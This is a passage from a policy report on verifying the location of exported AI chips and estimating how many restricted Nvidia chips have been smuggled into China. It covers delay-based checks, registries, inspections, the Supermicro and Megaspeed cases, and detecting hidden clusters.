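The objection that the checks are untested still partly holds. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties for customers who do not comply. Running the software on cooperative customers' chips does not show how the system would perform against an owner trying to deceive it.

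On security, Nvidia has kept its promise to avoid hardware controls, but the software is no longer optional for customers. The policy also does not settle what Commerce may do with the data, whether foreign governments will tolerate the audits, or who could restrain the holders of a worldwide register.

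## Can a chip's location be verified?

Congress is close to requiring location checks for exported AI chips, and Nvidia already requires some foreign customers to run software that reports where their chips are. The leading method, delay-based verification, times how quickly a chip responds to a signal, relying on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Its weaknesses come from the internet, the secret key that identifies each chip, and chips that don't respond.

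### Satellite positioning and network addresses

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early study by Brass and Aarne, advises against relying on satellite receivers in AI chips, like those that phones use to find their position to within a few metres. Satellite signals often fail to reach equipment inside a data centre, which is full of metal and radio interference. Civilian GPS also has no encryption, so an owner can feed the receiver false signals, as researchers have done with about $200 of equipment. Receivers that resist this need extra parts, such as several antennas, and a leading AI chip has little room for them.

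An internet address is also a poor guide to location. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which US rules bar from China, at internet addresses belonging to the state-owned carrier China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava warned that the chips might be elsewhere, with their traffic routed through China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Likewise, an address in Malaysia does not show that a chip is in Malaysia.

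### How delay-based verification works

The method uses trusted computers at known places, which engineers call landmark servers. A check has five steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in a protected part of each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number, which means it combines the number with its secret key in a calculation that nobody can do without the key.
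4. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number changes each time, so an owner cannot record a reply and reuse it. If the chip itself is to rely on the result, it must also check that the landmark server is real. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that a private data centre could otherwise imitate the servers and make the chip appear close to them.

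If the reply takes a time *t*, the signal has travelled to the chip and back. The distance *d* between the server and the chip therefore satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

where *v* is the speed of the signal. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fibre and 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. The time the chip takes to sign the number also counts towards *t*, which makes the limit on distance looser but never wrong.

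Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 2 ms. The chip is within 200 km if the signal travelled at fibre speed, and within 300 km even if its owner has a faster link, such as radio. This rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms over fibre and at least about 17 ms over any link. The chip could still be outside Singapore, because a 200 km radius also covers parts of Malaysia and Indonesia.

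An owner can delay a reply or send it by a roundabout route, but this only increases *t* and widens the circle, which still contains the chip's true position. This weakens an objection in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) that owners can route pings through proxy networks with relative ease. A proxy near the server would not help unless it could sign the challenge itself, because if it has to pass the challenge to the real chip, the reply comes back late.

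The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that an unusually wide circle would itself be a reason to investigate. IAPS proposes a fixed time limit for each server. If a reply takes longer, officials would treat the chip as possibly in a forbidden country until its owner provides better evidence.

With several servers, each reply gives a different circle, and the chip must be where they all overlap. A claimed location outside the overlap must be false. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this to rented chips, whose users cannot simply trust the provider's statement of where they are. The paper also shows that the positions of the probes used as landmarks need checking. Of the 169 probes that replied, one reported an impossibly short time for its registered location, apparently because its operator had recorded the location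 wrongly. The method finds a position that agrees with as many probes as possible, so it discarded the bad reading.

Some systems use delays to estimate a chip's most likely position instead of only ruling places out. This can be more precise, but an owner can shift the estimate by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites 2010 research in which added delays shifted it by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Officials enforcing export controls mainly need to know that a chip is outside certain countries, and the cruder method of ruling places out is safer for that.

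### Accuracy over the real internet

IAPS illustrates the method with signal times recorded between real data centres. In the first example, a server in Osaka checks a chip in Tokyo. The signal takes 4.665 ms each way, so at the speed signals travel through fibre, the chip must be within 933 km, which rules out China. In the second, somebody has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai. The signal now takes 24.24 ms each way, which raises the limit to 4,848 km. That no longer rules out China, so officials would need to investigate.

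The first result depends on assuming that the signal travels at fibre speed. If the check assumes the speed of light in a vacuum instead, the Tokyo chip's circle grows to about 1,400 km and reaches parts of China, so the check would fail to clear a chip that had never left Japan. Based on a moderate amount of experimentation, IAPS expects the stricter assumption to cause such failures often, perhaps in more than half of cases. A regulator could avoid many of them by putting a server in Tokyo.

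Internet traffic also takes long detours. In one of IAPS's examples, a message from Moscow to New York covers 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500 km. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are nine times as far apart. At fibre speed, a signal could travel 35,600 km each way in 356 ms. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so a delay that long doesn't rule out any location.

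A later implementation plan with the same title as the IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would have the landmark servers first measure delays to one another. The distances between the servers are known, so these delays show how far a signal normally travels in a given time. The plan sets the limit so that about 95% of these measurements fall within it. Each server would then contact the chip repeatedly, typically 20 times, and use the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a signal.

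The plan cites research that located computers to within 100 km in Europe using 80 servers, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. These results are promising, but according to the plan, accuracy still needs testing in the countries that may receive chips. Distance limits based on measured network speeds are also less certain than those based on the speed of light, because an owner with a private line could send signals faster than ordinary traffic and make a chip appear closer than it is. This would cost money and might leave traces in the network's routing records, so it is a more realistic option for a government than for a small smuggling company.

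A chip's location is hardest to verify near borders. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so an error that would not matter in Singapore could make a chip appear to be in the wrong country. Regulators would need more servers near such borders, or physical checks. Servers inside a hostile country would improve coverage, but its government could take them over more easily. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers moved the estimated position by about 700 km.

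IAPS thinks that detecting smuggling would take several dozen servers at most, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It estimates that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, 40 servers would cost $900,000 over three years. The larger network in a later estimate by IAPS researchers would cost millions of dollars a year, which is still little compared with the value of the chips.

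### Nvidia's chips and Fleet Intelligence

Recent Nvidia chips already have most of the necessary hardware. The H100 contains a protected area for confidential computing, which it can use to prove its identity to a remote computer. According to Transformer, developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s. This is good evidence that the chips can answer the challenge, but much weaker evidence that the check would work across thousands of sites or against an owner trying to defeat it.

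A GPU usually cannot run the whole exchange by itself. An ordinary processor in the same server receives the challenge, passes it to the GPU and sends back the signed answer. According to the implementation plan, this processor must not be able to copy the GPU's key or use it remotely. Otherwise, the check would show where the processor was, while the GPU might be somewhere else.

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, uses similar features. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it in 2025, while Nvidia was preparing it, as an optional program that customers would install themselves. It would estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking for ways to include the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The program was also meant to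 help operators check the health and inventory of their chips, as The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* notes, so it had a commercial use apart from export controls.

Foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI must now use the service. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, citing The Register, explains that each data-centre GPU leaves the factory with a digital certificate. The software collects data such as power use, temperature, system configuration and network delay, signs it with the certificate, and sends it to Nvidia. Nvidia and BIS inspectors can then compare the result with the site named on the export licence.

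A valid report shows that a chip with a particular identity was running and could reply within the measured time. It does not give a street address or identify the customer renting the chip. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that "tens of millions of GPUs" were in service in approved countries. Nvidia's figure of just over 100,000 chips is small by comparison, although the larger total may include chips too weak to matter.

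Nvidia runs the servers and receives the data. BIS might accept this because it can punish the company for false reports. Chinese inspectors working under a treaty probably would not accept it and would want servers that both governments controlled. The inspectors could use the same timing method, but they would also need to trust the keys that an American company had put in the chips.

CSET's *export controls* page summarises the centre's September 2026 comparison of the available methods. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen found that delay-based checks and physical inspections were the best ways to verify a chip's location. An accompanying cost-benefit analysis found delay-based checks more cost-effective, and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. This supports the claim that most verification should be automatic, but not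 that automatic checks can replace inspections entirely.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip cannot reply when it is switched off, in a crate or cut off from the internet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that delay-based checks reveal little about shipping and warehousing, before the buyer installs the chips. A smuggler may well move them at this stage, when officials expect no signal.

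A chip may later stop responding because its owner is repairing it, a firewall is blocking the signal, or somebody has sent it to China. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed to respond on an ordinary day, there would be 1,000 cases to investigate, most of them probably innocent. The implementation plan would require owners to open their firewalls to the landmark servers and to report when they sell or retire a chip. Officials would compare readings over hours or days before treating a fault as suspicious.

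Delay-based verification is most useful for letting honest owners show that their chips are where they should be. It may never locate a diverted chip, because the new owner can keep the chip offline, but it can show which buyers no longer account for the chips they bought. A rule that made unverified chips stop working would give owners a strong reason to verify them, but it would require the power to disable chips remotely, which is far more disruptive than checking their location.

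### Stolen keys and chip fingerprints

The signature shows that somebody used the right key, but not that the key is still inside the right chip. An attacker with enough skill and physical access might extract a key from a chip in China and use it on another device in Malaysia. The server would then correctly measure the distance to the device in Malaysia rather than to the chip in China.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small differences in how its hardware behaves, which are much harder to copy than a key. They build on a 2025 method in which many parts of a chip compete to read a shared counter and add one to it. The numbers each part reads depend on the order in which the parts reach the counter. That order differs from chip to chip, so a record of it can serve as a fingerprint.

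In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel changed the test to make these differences easier to measure. Their program runs on all of the GPU's processing units, varies which of them compete and when, and periodically resynchronises them. A starting number, called a seed, determines the variations. A verifier could presumably change the seed for each test so that an owner could not prepare the answer in advance.

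In small-scale tests, the fingerprinting method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. The tests do not show whether it could tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, or recognise one after years of heavy use. Regulators would also need a trusted first fingerprint of each chip, preferably from the factory. If producing a fingerprint takes much longer than the few milliseconds a signal spends travelling, the distance check and the fingerprint have to be separate steps, and designers must make sure that the same chip performs both.

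How much security a location check needs depends on who might try to defeat it. IAPS divides chip owners into those who would spend little on cheating and strongly fear being caught, those who would spend more but still want to hide their cheating, and those who do not mind being found out. A large American company is in the first group, and IAPS thinks even simple methods would deter it. A hostile government may be in the last group, and IAPS says a check would then need provably secure hardware or software. Location checks are thus closer to ready for export enforcement than for a treaty between rivals.

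Location verification may deter some large-scale cheating even if its security is imperfect. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* that large data-centre projects would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This is convincing if each chip needs a separate attack, but the number of chips is much less of an obstacle if an attacker finds a flaw that works on every chip of the same model.

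### Registries, inspections and shipment trackers

A delay-based check is more useful if officials know where the chip should be. A chip registry would list each chip's identifying number, buyer and permitted location. Mobile networks use a similar register to block phones reported stolen. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that BIS require notification when controlled AI chips are exported, re-exported or change owner. The think tank says BIS already has the power to do this.

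A registry alone records only what people report, so a dishonest buyer can leave a diverted chip on the list for years, and an honest buyer can forget to update it. Combining the registry with delay checks makes cheating harder. To pass off a chip in one country as being in another, a smuggler would need hardware registered to a nearby place or a convincing way to fake a distant location.

Inspectors can find things that neither method reveals, including chips that are switched off. They can compare serial numbers with the registry and see how the machines connect to one another. They need to check only a random sample of the chips. By the sampling formula in Shavit's plan, if an owner has secretly moved a tenth of its chips, checking 22 serial numbers gives a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are gone, the same chance requires about 230 checks. The inspectors must choose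 the numbers themselves, and they learn only what is there on the day they visit.

Inspections are rare. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told Semiconductor Engineering that they "don't really happen" and called the export system "kind of an honor-based system". Avellar considers inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, so she would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video tours directed by an auditor would need fewer staff, but an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

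Private auditors could carry out some inspections. Avellar describes a system in which BIS would accredit independent firms, although no such scheme existed when she wrote in July 2026. She suggests using delay-based checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. That would save money, but inspectors would also need to visit some sites at random. Otherwise an owner who faked the automatic replies would never be visited.

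Trackers hidden in shipments can help with the stage that delay checks miss. *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência* (Garattoni, August 2025) relayed a Reuters report that American officials had placed secret trackers in the packaging of some AI servers and inside some of the machines. The trackers could reveal that a shipment went on to China after its declared delivery. But a tracker in the packaging shows only where the packaging went, and a smuggler who finds it can remove it. Officials also have to reach the shipment before it leaves, so this method suits investigations of suspected smugglers better than routine checks on every buyer.

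### From single chips to clusters

Export officials can learn a lot by checking chips individually, but an inspector enforcing a limit on training also needs to know whether the chips are working together. The methods differ in how much they show about this.

| Method | What it shows about one chip | What it shows about a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | It is within a certain distance of a server | How many registered chips are in a region |
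| Registry | Who should have it, and where | How many chips an owner should have |
| Site inspection | Whether it was there that day | The number of chips and how they are connected |
| Shipment tracker | Where the shipment or server went | That hardware may have reached a site |

A thousand chips within 100 km of the same server might be in one building or spread across forty. IAPS says that this method would be impractical for locating large clusters if the error exceeded several kilometres. It cites research that achieved a median error below 10 km, but only where there were many well-placed servers.

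Nearby machines can check one another more precisely. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes a system in which neighbouring machines exchange signals, so that the others can detect when one is removed. Light travels about 200 metres through fibre in a millionth of a second, so if a reply arrived in that time, the machines would be within 100 metres of each other. Delays in real equipment make this limit looser. The signals can show that a group has stayed together, but they wouldn't reveal whether an owner had moved the whole group, so at least one machine also needs to prove its distance from an outside server.

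Chips in the same building do not necessarily form a training cluster, although MIRI's draft treaty would count them as one. Inspectors can examine the cables and switches inside a building, but they need network records to find links between sites. They also need to know that the building exists, and they cannot use delay checks or registries to find one full of unregistered chips.

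## How far export restrictions leak

The more chips are already unaccounted for, the more registries and delay checks will miss. The best evidence is about China, where buyers have obtained restricted Nvidia chips since the American controls began in 2022. Nobody has counted these chips directly, so researchers rely on criminal charges, news reports and online sales listings, each of which covers only part of the trade.

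### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's, and roughly as much as xAI had at the time. Epoch AI gave a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's capacity.

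Researchers can estimate how many chips are smuggled to China by counting them either where they leave the lawful supply chain or where they reach users. For the first method, Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then adjusted this figure down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

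The second route multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so dealers advertise, and reporters for two American newspapers found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The result is a median of about 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

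The range is wide because the model multiplies uncertain numbers. With 38 dealers selling 200 chips each, fewer than 8,000 chips would have entered China in 2024, while 150 dealers selling 12,000 each would have brought in 1.8 million. The model's range is narrower than this because dealers will not all be at the same extreme.

Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on alleged diversions, and the combined range is narrower than either one's. This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. The estimates share several cases and some of the same news reports, so the real uncertainty may be wider than the combined range.

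### How much smuggling investigators detect

The largest unknown in the first route is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The researchers drew on detection rates for tax evasion, about a quarter, and corporate fraud, about a third. They expect a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a regular offender can often trace earlier shipments too.

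Dividing the 282,000 H100-equivalents in known cases by the detection rate shows how strongly this assumption drives the answer.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 470,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 |

This division assumes that every allegation is accurate, whereas Epoch AI's model assumes that about 80% of what the reports allege is. The model also allows for uncertainty in the two largest cases, counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers as diverted, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips apparently missing from Megaspeed. Taking the middle of both ranges and then applying the 80% figure reduces the known total to about 150,000. If investigators detect a quarter of smuggling, the full total is about 610,000, fairly close to the model's estimate of 530,000.

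The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the known total, so a court ruling or a new inventory in either could change the estimate more than dozens of smaller discoveries.

### Other estimates and the customs records

CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. That implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they do not have, and several dealers can advertise the same chips.

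Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results, with 90% ranges in brackets. Zakaria's totals for both years include Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figures.

| | Grunewald and Fist | Zakaria | Epoch's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
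| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing capacity because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, which are much faster than H100s, while Zakaria assumes more of the older models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, since Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure and Epoch's researchers based their model of the resale market on the same pair's method.

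Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of capacity in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trading partners' records often disagree for innocent reasons, for example when one country records where goods were made and the other where they were shipped. Even so, a gap this large on a single route makes the lowest estimates hard to believe.

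### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that massive quantities then went to China. It specifies the amount diverted only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when it alleges that the total was at least $510 million worth.

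One of the three, former contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager in Taiwan, has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

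Sun's plea is the best evidence so far that a large scheme existed, but it does not show how many servers reached China. The $510 million corresponds to about 29,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's conversion, and the full $2.5 billion to 141,000. Singapore's investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases may provide more evidence. In November, the country's home affairs ministry complained that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer*).

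The case also exposes a weakness in physical inspection. According to the US Department of Justice, the group had thousands of non-working copies of the servers ready for inspectors after the real ones had gone. Counting boxes or serial numbers would not reveal the swap. A delay-based check might, because a copy has no working chip to sign the challenge.

### The Megaspeed case

The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, is less direct. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, mostly of the Blackwell generation, or some 111,000 H100-equivalents. Some of them might have been in storage or in transit, so the gap does not prove that anyone sent them to China.

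Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review of its customer Megaspeed had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. But Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a statement from the Justice and Commerce Departments described in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The New York Times claims that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia replies that it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

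Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told House members in December 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China", according to WXXI News. His assurance is less convincing because he used to make the same claim about all of Nvidia's chips, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations, but does not view the company as a target, according to a person quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

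On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence to obtain American exports, and the department will probably refuse to grant one, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A listing is an administrative decision that needs less evidence than a conviction. The earlier joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The company denies wrongdoing.

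Prosecutors are also examining whether businesses linked to Alice Huang helped smuggle Supermicro's products, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*. Supermicro says Megaspeed has never been its customer. Epoch AI treats the cases as separate because Megaspeed appears to have bought from other suppliers. If the cases overlap, the model might have counted some chips twice.

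### Smaller purchases and new prosecutions

Very little of the trade appears in public records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, so the purchases matter more than their size suggests. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

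The shipments are worth about 0.5 per cent of the sales in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named. Its report is good evidence that restricted chips still reach Chinese institutions, but it doesn't establish whether the total is closer to 300,000 chips or a million.

Investigators keep finding new cases. The US government has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, Business Today reports. In early October 2026 prosecutors accused a Californian man of sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China, according to Constantin. They brought that charge months after Epoch's researchers compiled their list, so some of the smuggling classed as undetected in the model may still be discovered.

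### Renting chips abroad

Epoch's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly say whether this covered renting. Companies concluded that it did not, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading chip importers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered rentals.

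The Institute for Progress (IFP) projects that rented chips will supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Megaspeed shows how large the rental business can be, even if the company diverted no chips. According to a Financial Times report cited by UA.News, its biggest customer is Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which also lent it money in 2024. Hindustan Times reports that another Malaysian data centre would serve a Chinese technology company. It is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers.

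The rule of November 2026 may shrink this business. According to National Law Review, BIS counts computing power across linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under the limit of about 750 H100s by splitting one customer's work among several centres. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, according to The Vanguard USA. Because the same chips can also train other models, BIS will depend on operators to report accurately what their customers do.

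ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses rented computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. The new rule partly addresses this, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use. Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones, because the operator can cut off a customer at any time and usually wants to keep buying American hardware.

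### Chips that China makes or buys legally

China's own chips are beyond the reach of American tracking, but they are still few compared with Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, makes the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would still be only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's output is growing faster. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, cannot buy the equipment it needs to make more advanced chips efficiently.

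Software also holds Chinese chips back. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for using them unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few years. They could still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. For a treaty inspector, the number of chips matters more than how they compare with Nvidia's, because two million weaker chips a year could supply many clusters above any proposed limit.

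China has also bought many chips legally. Before Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, China had bought nearly $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The US has allowed licensed sales of the more powerful H200 since January 2026. According to IFP, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said later that month that the company would resume production for China. But in August Nvidia said it earned almost nothing from Chinese data centres, which implies that it had delivered few of these chips by then.

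### Whether the controls have constrained China

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, out of some 22 million worldwide. That is about 9%, a small share for the world's second-largest economy, although counting rented chips would raise it. Prices also suggest that the restrictions limit supply. Epoch says that smuggled servers can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and few buyers would pay that much if they could easily get the chips legally.

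The leak is nevertheless large. At the median estimate, smuggling increased the capacity inside China by about half. CNAS concluded from its lower figure for 2024 that smuggling had probably undermined the American restrictions significantly. Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 pushed buyers towards the black market, where dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months, according to a Financial Times report cited by Epoch AI.

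It is harder to estimate how much computing power China would have had without the controls. Chinese companies would probably have bought far more Nvidia chips, but the Chinese government restricted imports of the H20 after the US allowed sales again in July 2025. Attributing the whole shortage to the controls would therefore overstate their effect, because some of it results from China's own policy.

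Export controls have probably reduced the total computing power available to Chinese developers, which limits how many experiments they can run and how many users they can serve. But the controls have not denied them the chips for any particular training run. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which 10,000 H100s could perform in less than four days at full speed, and some individual smuggling allegations involve several times that many chips.

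### How large a cluster the missing chips could form

For enforcing a limit on training, the total number of smuggled chips matters less than how many are in the same place. The table assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as MIRI's treaty team does. Its last column is for the trillion-weight model projected in Shavit's calculations. Real clusters would take longer than the table shows.

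| Chips in one cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reported $120 million order | 2,400 | 4.8 days | 1.7 years |
| Supermicro servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 | 29,000 | 10 hours | 51 days |
| GPUs apparently missing from Megaspeed | 111,000 | 2.5 hours | 13 days |
| Low end of Epoch's range | 290,000 | 57 minutes | 5 days |
| Epoch's median | 660,000 | 25 minutes | 2.2 days |

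No public evidence shows that anyone has gathered the smuggled chips into one cluster. Many dealers' orders are for a few hundred chips, which suggests that much of the stock is scattered among companies and universities. An earlier IAPS report, *AI chip smuggling into China*, considered a different pattern, in which a few cloud companies acting as fronts buy large quantities directly from Nvidia or server makers. The allegations in the Supermicro case are closer to that pattern, and a buyer supplied this way could assemble a large cluster quickly.

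At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the rate at Colossus, the median stock would need roughly 700 to 1,000 MW, depending on how many of the chips are newer models. A single site of that size would be among the largest in the world. If the stock were split equally among ten sites, each would need 70 to 100 MW, which is below the size at which Epoch AI's public searches work well. Each site would have about 66,000 H100-equivalents and could finish the larger run in the table in just over three weeks. Satellites, power records or informants might still reveal such a site.

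The chips may also be easier for the Chinese government to find than for the American government, because dealers can sell them legally in China and their owners have little reason to hide them there. If China joined a treaty, it could require these owners to register, which American export officials cannot do. Other governments would then have to judge whether the Chinese register was complete, and the independent estimates are too uncertain to help much. The 90% range of Epoch's estimate spans about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

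## Could a hidden cluster be found?

Registries and delay checks work on chips whose owners cooperate. If someone built a cluster from smuggled or unregistered chips, officials would have to look for the building, the equipment that serves it or the people who run it. The difficulty depends mostly on the cluster's size.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how each detection method weakens as a cluster shrinks. The table lists the cooling equipment the paper describes, power use calculated at Colossus's rate of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and ordinary sites with similar equipment or power use.

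| H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Ordinary sites that resemble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Aluminium smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Paper mills, chip factories, big hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
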